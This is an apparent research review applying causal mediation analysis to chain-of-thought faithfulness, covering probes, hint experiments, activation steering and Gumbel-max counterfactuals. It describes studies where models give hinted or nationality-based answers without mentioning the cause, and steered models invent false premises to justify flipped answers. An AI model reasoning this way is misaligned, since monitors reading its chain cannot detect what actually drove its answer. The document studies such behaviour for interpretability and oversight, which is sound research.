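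Bulut then rebuilt a published probe, using public data with 256 runs by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on each of 128 mathematics problems. Four tokens into the reasoning, the probe scored 0.849 across problems, close to the published 0.84. It scored 0.496 when comparing runs of the same problem, which was possible for the 22 problems with enough successes and failures. On another public dataset, with 192,315 runs by DeepSeek-R1, Bulut predicted each run's success from the success rate of the other runs on the same problem. This predictor, which does not use the text of the question or the reasoning, scored 0.873.

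When Bulut trained probes to look for differences between runs of the same problem, three of the 22 problems did show a real signal, with scores of 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. In two of these, the failed runs were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning. The tests cover only mathematics and one small model, but they show that a problem's difficulty can produce nearly all of a correlation that looks like information about a particular chain.

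Bulut also found a less obvious difference between arms, the number of tokens a model may still write. Researchers sometimes cut a chain at successive points, let the model continue from each, and call the first point with a high success rate a breakthrough. But a later cut leaves the model less work within the same token limit. When Bulut raised the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, some apparent breakthroughs disappeared because the model could then solve the same problems from the first 16 tokens of its chain.

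To correct for this, Bulut compared continuing a chain with restarting on the same total number of tokens. Only one of 178 combinations of problem and model had a prefix with a large advantage that a restart of 4,096 tokens could not make up for. Continuing still beat restarting in all nine cases that allowed an exact comparison for long prefixes, but giving the restart more tokens usually made up the difference.

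### The instruction

The instruction is another candidate confounder, because it shapes both the chain and the answer. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, built causal graphs from three variables: the instruction Z, the chain X and the answer Y. They kept the instruction fixed and altered the chain by supplying correct reasoning or inserting errors. Then they kept the chain fixed and altered the instruction by rewording it or adding a sentence such as "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong answer. If the change in accuracy was statistically significant, they drew an arrow from the altered variable to the answer.

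This gives four types of graph. Bao and colleagues sorted 24 combinations of model and task into them:

| Type | Chain affects answer | Instruction affects answer directly | Their interpretation | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, causal chain | Yes | No | The model reasons | 4 |
| II, common cause | No | Yes | The model explains an answer it already has | 5 |
| III, full connection | Yes | Yes | A mixture | 10 |
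| IV, isolation | No | No | The answer comes straight from the question, or at random | 5 |

GPT-3.5 behaved very differently on two tasks. On grade-school word problems, errors in the chain cut its accuracy from 74% to 2%, while a suggested wrong answer made no difference. On six-digit addition, errors in the chain lowered accuracy only from 78% to 76%, while a suggested wrong answer lowered it to 23%. The model hardly needed the chain for addition. It got 96% of the sums right when it answered immediately, and when it wrote out a chain, 65% of its responses had an incorrect chain but a correct answer.

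Type II is named for the idea that the instruction is a common cause, or confounder, of the chain and the answer. That fairly describes why the chain and answer are correlated in ordinary transcripts. But the instruction can't confound the test of the chain, because Bao and colleagues kept it fixed during that test. The test of the instruction shows that the prompt has a path to the answer that does not go through the written chain.

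The types are less certain than the table suggests. A missing arrow means only that a test found no significant change, which depends partly on the number of questions. With GPT-3.5, a suggested wrong answer lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on a logic task with 600 questions, and this counted as an effect. A larger drop of 2.5 points on another logic task, with 204 questions, did not count, so that task was classified as type I.

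Bao and colleagues also chose their alterations partly by whether they worked. Negating statements at the beginning or in the middle of a chain made little difference, so they negated those in the last third. Shuffling the steps or swapping names usually made the model restart its reasoning, so they dropped those methods. An arrow from chain to answer therefore means that altering the chain in some way, often near its end, changes the accuracy.

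A model's type can change between studies. The follow-up study, *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025), classified GPT-4 as type IV on the same word problems where the 2024 paper had classified it as type I. GPT-4's baseline accuracy is 94.6% in both papers, so the change probably comes from the tests. The 2024 tests included perfect working, which can only raise accuracy, while the 2025 tests used only damaged chains, which lowered GPT-4's accuracy by just 1.4 points.

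Fu and colleagues' main finding is that models trained to reason at length fit type I in 63% of cases, compared with 30% for ordinary models. For the reasoning models, they added a fourth variable, the long thinking before the visible working. Scrambling DeepSeek-R1's thinking hardly affected its accuracy on nine-digit sums, but scrambling the visible working cut it from 99.6% to 27.8%. They could separate the two because DeepSeek-R1's thinking is open to inspection. If it were hidden, nobody could hold it fixed while changing the visible working.

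### The model's prior belief

A model may favor an answer before it reasons, and that preference could influence both what it writes and what it concludes. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split the probability of reasoning R and answer A, given a question Q, into one factor for each, and add a prior belief B to both:

P(A, R | Q, B) = P(A | Q, R, B) · P(R | Q, B).

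They measure B by asking the model for the answer without reasoning and recording the probability of each option. The more concentrated the probability is on one option, the stronger the belief.

Their most detailed results are for the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B on commonsense questions. When its belief was strong, it wrote shorter chains, used fewer words to rule out the other options, and more often gave the answer it had favored at the start. Reasoning did not improve accuracy on this task (71% without a chain, 69% with one), but on algebra problems it raised accuracy from 22% to 34%.

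These are correlations across questions, and Wan and colleagues point out that the question itself is a confounder. They control for this by grouping questions on which the model was about equally confident. This only partly solves the problem, because such questions can still differ in many other ways.

Conditioning on the belief B changes nothing once the question is fixed. Wan and colleagues compute B from the question and the model, so it has one value for a given model and question. P(A | Q, R, B) therefore equals P(A | Q, R), and P(R | Q, B) equals P(R | Q). Belief can make reasoning and answers vary together across a set of questions, but it cannot differ between two arms that start from the same question.

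### An answer computed before the chain

The same reasoning applies to a more worrying possibility, that the network computes its answer before it writes the first step. Researchers call the chain that follows post-hoc reasoning.

The network computes the early answer, e, from the prompt x, and e may influence the steps, the final answer or both. Across many prompts, e confounds the relationship between the steps and the final answer, because when e is right, the model tends to write correct working and a correct answer even if it never uses the working.

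Now fix the prompt. Since x determines e, adding e to what we already hold fixed changes nothing:

P(y | x, a, s, e) = P(y | x, a, s),

where a stands for the earlier steps. Suppose the model has already computed 647 for 204 + 443 when an experimenter forces the tens line to "0 + 4 = 5", and it answers 647 anyway. The measured effect of the tens line is zero, and zero is the right value. The early answer has not biased the measurement. It is part of the direct path from the prompt to the answer, and the reason the step has so little to do.

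### Editing the early answer

To test whether an early answer influences the final one, researchers have to change the early answer without changing the prompt, which means editing the model's internal values. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* with five small models and four kinds of yes-or-no question. They recorded internal values at the last token before the chain, averaged them separately for runs that ended in "yes" and in "no", and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction, w. A run's alignment with w predicted its final answer with a score of at least 0.98 on two tasks, 0.81 to 0.96 on a third, and 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most.

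They then added a multiple of w to the internal values at one layer while the model wrote its chain and answer:

v′ = v + αw.

This often flipped the answer, and in every case it worked better than adding a random direction of the same size.

In some chains that led to flipped answers, the model invented a false premise that supported the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, the premises remained true but the conclusion no longer followed from them. The first kind suggests an influence that runs through the chain, and the second suggests one that bypasses it. Many responses fit neither kind. When Cox and colleagues rechecked 200 responses, the first round of labels had 47 of the first kind, 40 of the second, and 108 with both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow.

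The edit was also broader than a change to the early answer. Cox and colleagues added w at every token after the prompt, including the tokens of the final answer, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced the answer directly. They suggest stopping the edit before the answer begins. One could also give the chain written under the edit to the unedited model. The text alone determines that model's internal values, so if the model also gave the flipped answer, the written chain would be enough to explain the flip.

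Reasoning can also change a model's early answer. On questions about anachronisms, the prediction from w was nearly perfect for all five models. Replacing the chain with an ellipsis changed only 2% to 14% of their answers, so they could usually answer the same way without it. But a chain with a misleading error changed 52% to 78% of their answers.

Models trained to reason give conflicting results. Cox and colleagues found that editing had a negligible effect on GPT-OSS-20B compared with random directions, even for anachronisms, where they could predict the model's answer well in advance. But in *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) changed two other reasoning models' decisions about whether to call an external tool. A probe could predict these decisions before the first token of reasoning with a score above 0.9. At the strongest settings, editing flipped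 between 11% and 79% of them, depending on the model, the test and the direction of the edit. Editing along a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none.

In one of their examples, a user asks to hear "Baby Shark" and the only available tool sets the volume. The unedited model explains that it cannot play music, while the edited model generates reasoning that leads it to set the volume to 100.

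The edit again continued throughout the response, so it changed more than the early decision. With Qwen3-4B, editing toward a tool call flipped 62% of decisions on one test when the model reasoned first, and 29% when it did not. Part of the effect may therefore depend on the written reasoning, but reasoning also gives the edit more tokens to act on.

### Arithmetic without an early answer

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, looked for early answers in problems that take several steps and found none. A typical problem states that A is 1 + B and that B is 2 + 3, and asks for A. The chain repeats both equations, works out that B is 5, substitutes 5 into the equation for A, and stops where the model has to supply the 6. All values are single digits. They trained probes at each position in the text to read off the value of each variable.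 For problems of this form, the best probe of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model found the value of A 18% of the time before the chain began and 100% of the time during it. It found B, which takes one addition, about half the time before the chain. Eight other models also did not reach an accurate value of A until they were writing the chain.

They then used activation patching, which replaces internal values in one run with values from another. They supplied the text of the chain, swapped in values from a different problem (one equation and four layers at a time), and checked whether the model gave the other problem's answer. Because the text stayed the same, values swapped in at the question could affect the answer only by routes that bypass the written tokens. Swaps at the question had little effect, while swaps in the later part of the chain often changed the answer.

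This is evidence of a weak direct path from question to answer, at least for chains of this form, where the text just before the answer is "A = 1 + 5, A =". Only one addition remains at that point, and the question adds little that would help with it.

Kudo and colleagues attribute the contrast with earlier findings on post-hoc reasoning to the difference in tasks. A model can often judge a sentence about sports from memory, but has to work out a multi-step sum. This fits the results of Cox and colleagues, whose predictions were weakest on logical deduction. Model size may also matter. The nine models in the arithmetic study had between 3 and 34 billion parameters, and a model that can do two additions without writing out any steps could well have the answer before its chain begins.

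## Separating what a hint does through the chain from what it does directly

Kudo and colleagues tested for a direct path from question to answer by swapping values inside the network. Researchers can run a similar test with text alone. They add a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and collect one chain written with the hint and one written without it. They then give the model either the hinted question with the chain written without the hint, or the original question with the chain written with the hint, and record how often it gives the hinted answer.

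The result affects whether someone monitoring a model's reasoning can detect the influence of a hint that the chain doesn't mention. If the hint works through the chain, the text contains a slanted argument that a reader could in principle catch. The chain may look just as it would have without the hint if the hint works directly.

### Total, controlled and natural effects

Let x₀ be the plain question, x₁ the same question with the hint, and C(x) the chain the model writes after question x. Y(x, c) is 1 if the model gives the hinted answer after question x and chain c, and 0 if it gives another answer. With E for the average over runs, the hint has these effects:

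- Total effect: TE = E[Y(x₁, C(x₁))] − E[Y(x₀, C(x₀))]. The hint is present throughout or absent throughout.
- Controlled direct effect: CDE(c) = E[Y(x₁, c)] − E[Y(x₀, c)]. The experimenter picks one chain c and uses it with both questions.
- Natural direct effect: NDE = E[Y(x₁, C(x₀))] − E[Y(x₀, C(x₀))]. The question gains the hint, but the chain stays as the model would have written it without the hint.
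- Natural indirect effect: NIE = E[Y(x₀, C(x₁))] − E[Y(x₀, C(x₀))]. The question stays plain, and only the chain changes.

Robins and Greenland introduced the natural effects in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992). Pearl gave them their current names and general definitions in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001.

Pearl illustrates how far the two direct effects can differ with a drug that works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with the drug. The drug's natural direct effect on this patient is zero, because it is defined with aspirin held at the amount the patient takes when untreated, which is none. The controlled direct effect is not zero if the experimenter holds aspirin at an ordinary dose.

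There is no controlled indirect effect, because an experimenter can block the path through the chain by fixing the chain, but the direct path has no variable on it to fix. To estimate the natural indirect effect, the experimenter instead leaves out the hint and supplies the chain it would have produced.

### A table with four cells

Suppose that a model has one plain chain and one hinted chain for a question, and gives the hinted answer with these probabilities:

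| | Plain chain | Hinted chain |
|---|---|---|
| No hint in the question | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Hint in the question | 0.30 | 0.85 |

The natural direct effect is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, and the natural indirect effect is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. Together they make 0.50, but the total effect is 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75. The missing 0.25 is an interaction, which arises only when the hint and the hinted chain are both present:

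0.85 − 0.40 − 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.25.

*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives this formula as one part of a four-way split by the statistician Tyler VanderWeele, who calls that part the mediated interaction. It could arise if, for example, the slanted chain makes competing answers almost equally likely and the hint then determines which one the model gives.

The controlled direct effect depends on which chain the experimenter freezes. It is 0.20 with the plain chain, the same as the natural direct effect, and 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45 with the hinted chain. Pearl proved that the total effect always equals the natural indirect effect minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse change removes the hint while keeping the hinted chain, which lowers the probability by 0.45, so the total effect is 0.30 − (−0.45) = 0.75. In a linear model, adding and removing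 the hint have equal and opposite direct effects, so the ordinary direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

The percentage of a hint's effect that the chain carries is therefore ambiguous. Here it is 40% if we leave out the interaction (0.30 of 0.75) and 73% if we count the interaction as part of the chain's share (0.55 of 0.75).

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) takes the second option for agents. It changes one action, pins all later actions to those of the original run to get a direct effect, and defines the mediated effect as the rest of the total effect. The two parts add up to the total by construction, so their sum is no evidence that the estimates are right. An earlier version of the paper reported the sum as a check and found a discrepancy of about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷. The current version explains that this was only rounding error. The better check was an artificial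 chain designed so that half the effect ran through later steps, and the method recovered that half.

### Filling the crossed cells

Two cells of the table come from ordinary runs. The other two pair a question with a chain the model wrote for a different question, and nobody can observe the equivalent in medicine.

Suppose half of all patients take aspirin when they are not on a drug, and the drug cures half of the patients who take aspirin with it and none of those who don't. Trials that randomly assign both the drug and aspirin can establish these rates. To calculate the natural direct effect, we also need to know how many patients would recover if they all took the drug but kept the aspirin habits they have without it. The answer is 50% if the habitual aspirin takers are exactly the patients the combination can cure, 0% if they are exactly the other patients, and 25% if the two traits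 are unrelated.

Researchers have to assume that the traits are unrelated to settle on 25%. Pearl's general condition is that Y(x₁, c) is independent of C(x₀), possibly after adjusting for background variables. Statisticians call this a cross-world assumption because it links an outcome in a world with the treatment to a mediator in a world without it. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomized crossover trial, in which each patient gets both the drug and the placebo at different times, cannot separate the direct and indirect effects without special assumptions. According to *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025), identifying natural effects requires either the cross-world assumption or an assumption that the model has a particular form.

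Some researchers therefore prefer other quantities. Naimi et al. (2014) argue that the dispute over natural effects depends on whether one wants the mathematical quantity itself or the change in the world that it represents. They suggest that controlled direct effects may be more useful for public health.

For a language model, an experimenter can simply run the crossed cell. They let the model write a chain after the plain question, paste that chain after the hinted question, and sample an answer. Only the text carries over from the first run, and the answer gets new random numbers, so the two runs have no hidden connection. For any one question,

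P(Y(x₁, C(x₀)) = 1) = Σ P(c | x₀) · P(hinted answer | x₁, c),

where the sum runs over all chains c. The natural direct effect is therefore an average of controlled direct effects, weighted by how often the model writes each chain without the hint.

The independence holds within a question but not across questions, because an ambiguous question may make the model both write a hesitant chain and follow the hint. Experimenters can avoid this by crossing the chains within each question and averaging afterwards.

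The transplant also resembles an alternative to natural effects that *Bounds for causal mediation effects* describes. Researchers imagine splitting a treatment into two components, one acting on the mediator and the other on the outcome, and setting each separately. This requires assumptions about one world at a time, but in medicine it may be hard to find a real drug that splits this way. With a language model the split is easy, because the experimenter can show the hint while the model writes the chain and remove it before the model answers.

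### From altered questions to silent hints

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, applied mediation analysis to chains of thought before the hint experiments, with a much larger change to the prompt. They had GPT-4 alter each question, for example by changing "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" to ask about Neptune instead. They then paired the original question with the chain for the altered one to get an indirect effect, and the altered question with the original chain to get a direct effect. Both effects are falls in accuracy, in percentage points:

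| | StrategyQA, indirect | StrategyQA, direct | GSM8K, indirect | GSM8K, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 15.3 | 9.1 | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 | 40.0 | 22.2 | 21.0 | 30.0 |

On arithmetic, ChatGPT's accuracy depended almost entirely on the chain, while GPT-4's depended more on the question. But this design's crossed cells contain obvious mismatches, such as a question about Vulcan followed by reasoning about Neptune. GPT-4 may have had a smaller indirect effect because it was better at disregarding a chain about the wrong problem.

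For models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, Paul and colleagues supplied chains written by GPT-4 and called the result a controlled indirect effect, a quantity that Pearl argued cannot exist. They measured the effect of swapping one supplied chain for another, which is informative about whether a model uses a chain. This is not an effect of the question on the model's answer, because the model never wrote a chain in response to the question.

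A short hint disturbs the text much less. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, crossed plain and hinted chains for multiple-choice questions and measured the probability of the hinted option. They tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B on two of those datasets. The models always chose the most probable token, so each model produced one plain chain and one hinted chain per question.

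They kept only the cases where the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one and the chain did not mention the hint. For the three smaller models, at least 80% of the changed answers came with such a chain. The effects varied with the type of hint:

| Hint | Where it appears | Larger effect | Cases for gemma-3-4b, from 2,376 ARC-Easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | A sentence giving a Stanford professor's opinion | Depends on model and dataset | 1,181 |
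| Metadata | An answer given in XML tags | Usually direct | 2,272 |
| Black squares | Squares beside the right options in worked examples, and beside one option in the question | Usually indirect | 69 |

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three smaller models on all three datasets. A chain can therefore carry a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. The direct effect was larger than the indirect effect on two datasets for Gemma, and smaller on two for Llama-3-8B. The Llama result probably rests on few cases, because many of the model's hinted chains were empty. In another test by Zaman and Srivastava, only 24 and 16 of its chains on those two datasets were usable.

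Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the metadata hint gives the model the answer, so the chain merely justifies it, while the squares are subtle enough that the model works them into its reasoning. That may be right, but the last column of the table shows that the two hints were tested on very different sets of questions. The metadata hint worked on nearly every question, and the squares worked on about 3% of them. The model may have been unsure about those few and would have relied on its chain whichever hint it was given. Comparing the hints on questions where both worked would settle this.

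The estimates therefore describe only questions where a hint changed the answer. The professor hint changed only 161 of Llama-3.2-3B's 2,376 answers on ARC-Easy, and its effects on the other 2,215 could be quite different.

It was also hard to ensure that the chains were silent about the hint. Zaman and Srivastava used another language model to judge whether each chain was silent, and compared its judgments with their own labels for 100 chains. The rates they report imply that 16 of these chains credited the hint and that the judge caught 5 of them. With Qwen-3-32B and the professor hint on OpenbookQA, the judge classed 55 chains as silent, but all 55 contained words from the hint. Zaman and Srivastava left this combination out of the mediation analysis.

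For Qwen-3-32B with the metadata hint, the indirect effect was negative on both datasets: chains written with the hint made the hinted answer less likely once the hint was removed. Zaman and Srivastava think chains may play a suppressive role in reasoning models when a hint is implicit. Since the model did give the hinted answer when the hint was present, the hint's direct effect at the moment of answering must have more than offset the chain's effect. The hinted option was never the model's original choice, so its probability started at one half or less and could not fall by more than that.

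### Chains that contain their conclusion

When a chain ends with "so the answer is B", the model can copy the answer from that line, as it can from the closing line of the column sum. Freezing such a chain makes the hint's direct effect look small and its indirect effect look large, even if the earlier lines contribute nothing to the answer.

The post *Do models say what they learn?* describes a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to judge loan applications, with rewards for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. After training, about 99.5% of its recommendations followed nationality, though it never gave nationality as a reason. In an exchange under the post, the researchers described taking 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality, switching the nationality in the prompt, keeping the reasoning unchanged and asking for the recommendation again. About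 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, and the researchers concluded that nationality acts mostly through the reasoning.

In this experiment, the direct and indirect effects add up to approximately the total effect, with almost no interaction. When a Canadian's application appears with reasoning written for an American, the recommendation has to match either the prompt or the reasoning. It matches the prompt in 15% of cases, so the direct effect is about 0.15 and the indirect effect is about 0.85.

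Commenters objected that the reasoning tends to end in a verdict, for instance that the applicant is likely to repay the loan on time, so the model only has to turn that verdict into "approve". One commenter was surprised that as many as 15% of the recommendations changed.

One of the researchers responded with two further experiments. In the first, they removed the marker that closes the reasoning, so that the model could add to it before making its recommendation. In the second, they deleted the second half of the reasoning and let the model continue from there.

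| Reasoning kept from the original run | Recommendations changed by switching nationality |
|---|---|
| All of it, closed | 15% |
| All of it, left open | 25% |
| First half | 63% |

In one of the reversals, the model added a sentence about the applicant's relatively high income to reasoning that had led to a rejection, and then accepted the application.

All three percentages measure a direct effect of nationality, one that does not pass through the text that was kept. The effect grows from 15% to 63% as less text is kept, so the objection is correct. "Mostly through the reasoning" is true only if the reasoning includes its verdict. But the 63% also includes any influence of the new nationality on the arguments in the rewritten second half, which most people would count as acting through the reasoning.

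Neither figure distinguishes a model whose arguments lead to its verdict from one that writes padding and then gives a verdict based on nationality alone. To tell them apart, one would keep the reasoning up to the verdict, delete the verdict, and ask for a recommendation immediately. If the recommendation followed the new nationality, the earlier arguments had little effect on it.

Another prediction from the comments is that longer training would weaken the indirect effect. A model that relies on its own reasoning fails whenever that reasoning goes wrong, but it would always be right if it used the nationality in the prompt directly. The 85% may therefore hold only for this model at this stage of training.

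### Transplanting part of a chain

Cutting a chain at successive points shows how much of the hint's influence is already in the text before the final answer. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues did this in *Thought Branches* (2025), using a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and exam-style multiple-choice questions. The hint was a professor's endorsement of a wrong answer. They ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without, and chose 40 problems on which the hint raised the probability of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each, they hand-picked one chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

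They cut each chain after its first sentence, its second, and so on. At every cut they placed the kept sentences after the plain question and sampled 100 continuations, which estimates

P(hinted answer | x₀, do(first i sentences = those of the hinted chain)).

In most chains this probability rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. If only the verdict carried the hint's influence, the probability would have stayed flat until the last sentences. The model without the hint also did not immediately reject the transplanted reasoning. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. Across all their chains, the word "Wait", which often marks a change of course, appeared 30% less often when the hint was present.

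The way they chose the chains limits what the rising curves show. Suppose the model gives answer B in 20% of runs without the hint and 40% with it. The chains that lead to B without the hint would probably also show rising curves when cut in the same way, since they too contain an argument for B. The curves show that the text is enough to produce the answer once the hint is removed, and that its effect builds up over the chain. Measuring how much of that effect comes from the hint would require averaging over all chains written with the hint, including those that ended in other answers, and comparing them with chains written without it. The figure for "Wait" makes such a comparison.

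The 40 problems are also ones where the hint changed the model's answer. Macar and colleagues note that hints fail to do this more than 80% of the time.

*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) repeats the design with medical questions and 40 silent chains. It uses a stricter threshold, including a question only if the misleading cue makes the suggested answer more frequent by over 20 points, but it estimates this rise from only ten runs with the cue and ten without. If a cue had no effect and the model gave the suggested answer half the time, a rise that large would still appear by chance for about 13% of questions. Some of the chains could therefore come from questions on which the cue has no effect.

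### The recanting witness

An experimenter can transplant the first sentences of a chain as a block because they come directly after the prompt, but a single step from the middle follows earlier steps that the hint also changes.

Let A(x) be the earlier steps the model writes after question x, and S(x, a) the step under study, which depends on the question and on the earlier steps a. To isolate what the hint does through this step, we want the answer to depend on the step as written with the hint, and on everything else as it would be without the hint:

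Y(x₀, A(x₀), S(x₁, A(x₁))).

The earlier steps appear twice, once as written without the hint and once with it. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) call such a variable a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story. They proved that no set of experiments can determine such an effect given only the causal graph.

Their medical example is the AIDS drug AZT. In their graph, AZT can cause pneumonia, which affects survival both directly and by leading patients to take antibiotics. We can't identify AZT's effect on survival with antibiotic use held at its level without AZT, because pneumonia would have to be present for one path and absent for the other. We can identify the effect if painkiller use is held fixed instead, because patients take painkillers for headaches, another side effect, and headaches don't otherwise affect survival.

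For a chain of thought, suppose one early line favors the hinted answer in 1/3 of runs without the hint and 2/3 of runs with it. The step under study copies that line, and the model gives the hinted answer if either the early line or the step favors it. Without the hint, then, the model gives the hinted answer in 1/3 of runs. Now we combine the early line from a run without the hint and the step from a run with it:

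| How the two runs are related | P(hinted answer) | Effect of the hint through the step |
|---|---|---|
| Any run that favors the hinted answer without the hint also does so with it | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| The runs are independent | 7/9 | 4/9 |
| The hint reverses the early line in every run | 1 | 2/3 |

All three rows have the same frequencies, both in ordinary runs and in runs with overwritten lines. They differ only in how the two runs' sampling noise is related. Avin and colleagues based their proof on a pair of models much like the first and third rows, which agree on every experiment but give 5/6 and 1 for the crossed quantity. An experimenter who pastes a step from one run into another, with fresh noise for each, will get the middle row. That result is well defined, but it describes two unrelated runs. What would have happened within a single run depends on how its noise carries over from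 one prompt to the other.

The problem does not arise if the experimenter measures only what the hint adds at the step under study. To do this, the experimenter keeps the earlier steps from a run without the hint, shows the hint only while the model writes that step, and then removes it. Each earlier step then has a single value, so by Avin and colleagues' theorem, experiments can identify the effect, provided that no hidden variable influences several parts of the chain. In the example, the effect is zero because the step merely copies the early line.

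The same difficulty affects analyses that pick out certain sentences and leave the rest of the chain alone. Macar and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates whose resumes were identical except for the name, with 500 chains per version. They grouped the sentences by meaning and used a regression to estimate how much of the difference in decisions between Black women and White men passes through whether these groups appear. The average was 77.5%, and the mediation was statistically significant for five of eight resumes. Reading this as a causal share requires assuming that nothing else in the chain responds to the name and then influences both which of these sentences appear and what the model decides.

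## What this same run would have answered

In the recanting witness problem, the result of combining text from two runs depends on how the sampling noise in one relates to the noise in the other. The same difficulty affects a simpler question: if a run wrote step s and got the right answer, would it have gotten a wrong answer if it had written s′ instead? Averages over fresh rollouts do not settle this, because the answer depends on keeping the run's original noise. Statisticians call such an answer a unit-level counterfactual.

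### What the averages leave open

Suppose a model answers correctly 70% of the time after s and 40% of the time after s′, and that these figures are exact. Every run is then right after both steps, right only after s, right only after s′, or wrong after both. We want the second share, r, the runs that s would rescue and s′ would spoil. It must be at least 30%, to account for the gap in accuracy, and it can be at most 60%, because only 60% of runs go wrong after s′. In general, with p for the accuracy after s and q for the accuracy after s′,

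max(0, p − q) ≤ r ≤ min(p, 1 − q).

| How the outcomes pair up | Right after both | Right only after s | Right only after s′ | Wrong after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No run does worse under s | 40% | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| The noise is independent | 28% | 42% | 12% | 18% |
| As many runs as possible change | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0% |

All three rows give 70% accuracy when s is forced and 40% when s′ is forced, so more forced runs would not show which row is right. The rows differ in the probability that a run that wrote s and answered correctly would have answered incorrectly with s′. This probability is 43% in the first row, 60% in the second and 86% in the third.

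The first row relies on monotonicity, the assumption that switching from s′ to s never turns a right answer into a wrong one. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) describes this kind of assumption as plausible but untestable. Monotonicity can easily fail in a chain of thought, because a planted error may prompt the model to recheck its work and catch a second mistake it would otherwise have missed.

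The range narrows to a single value if either accuracy is 0 or 1. This always happens when a model picks the most probable token every time, since there is no noise to hold fixed. One run with each step is then enough to show what the same run would have answered.

### Replaying the noise

An experimenter can save a language model's sampling noise and reuse it, usually with the Gumbel-max construction. Oberst and Sontag used this construction to ask how patients would have fared under a different treatment policy, though nobody can save and reuse the randomness in a patient's outcome.

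1. For every token t in the vocabulary, the sampler draws a random number Uₜ from the Gumbel distribution, for which P(U ≤ u) = exp(−exp(−u)).
2. It adds this number to the token's log probability and writes the token with the largest sum, log pₜ + Uₜ. The chance that token t wins is exactly pₜ, so the model writes each text as often as it would with an ordinary sampler.
3. The experimenter looks up the noise behind the observed text, or infers it from the text if nobody saved it.
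4. The experimenter changes the step. The model computes new probabilities for each later token, the sampler adds the old noise for that position, and the largest sum wins again.

Suppose the next token is a 4 with probability 0.7 or a 5 with probability 0.3, and that the altered step changes these to 0.4 and 0.6. Here are two runs that both wrote 4:

| | Noise for 4 and 5 | Sums with the original step | Sums with the altered step | New token |
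|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 1.0 and 0.2 | 0.64 and −1.00 | 0.08 and −0.31 | 4 |
| Second run | 0.2 and 0.9 | −0.16 and −0.30 | −0.72 and 0.39 | 5 |

The two transcripts are identical, yet the altered step changes only the second run.

If nobody saved the noise, the text only narrows down what it could have been. Ravfogel and colleagues give a procedure for sampling noise consistent with the text. At each position, they draw the winning token's sum of log probability and noise from a Gumbel distribution, then draw the other tokens' sums conditional on falling below it. Subtracting the log probabilities leaves the noise. Repeating this gives a range of possible counterfactuals. In the example, 57% of the noise consistent with a 4 produces a 4 again after the change, and 43% produces a 5.

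The method matches noise to tokens by their position in the text, which is a problem in long chains. If the altered step leads the model to write one more token before it answers, the model samples its answer with noise that wasn't used for the original answer. In the earlier example, the two outcomes could then be independent, in which case r would be 42%.

### Counterfactual stability

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) uses a two-token example to explain the appeal of Gumbel noise. Token A has probability 0.6, token B has 0.4, and the sampler picks A. Changing the earlier text then raises A to 0.7 and lowers B to 0.3. It would be strange if the same run now produced B, since the change made B less likely.

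Oberst and Sontag's condition of counterfactual stability rules this out. Let pᵢ be the original probability of the observed token i, and p′ᵢ its probability after the change. The counterfactual token cannot be j if

p′ᵢ / pᵢ ≥ p′ⱼ / pⱼ.

So another token j can replace the observed token i only if j's probability rose relative to i's. Gumbel-max satisfies this condition because i originally had the larger sum of log-probability and noise, and with the same noise, only such a rise can give j the larger sum.

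With only two possible outcomes, stability implies monotonicity, so if a single token decided between a right and a wrong answer, r would be exactly 30% under Gumbel-max. But stability applies to one draw at a time, and does not guarantee this for an answer that comes many tokens after the step.

### Why the sampler is a convention

Many other samplers produce the same probabilities. A common one lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, gives each a stretch as long as its probability, and picks the token where a random point lands. The order of the tokens doesn't affect how often each is drawn, but it does affect the counterfactual, which is the token the same point would have picked if the probabilities had been different.

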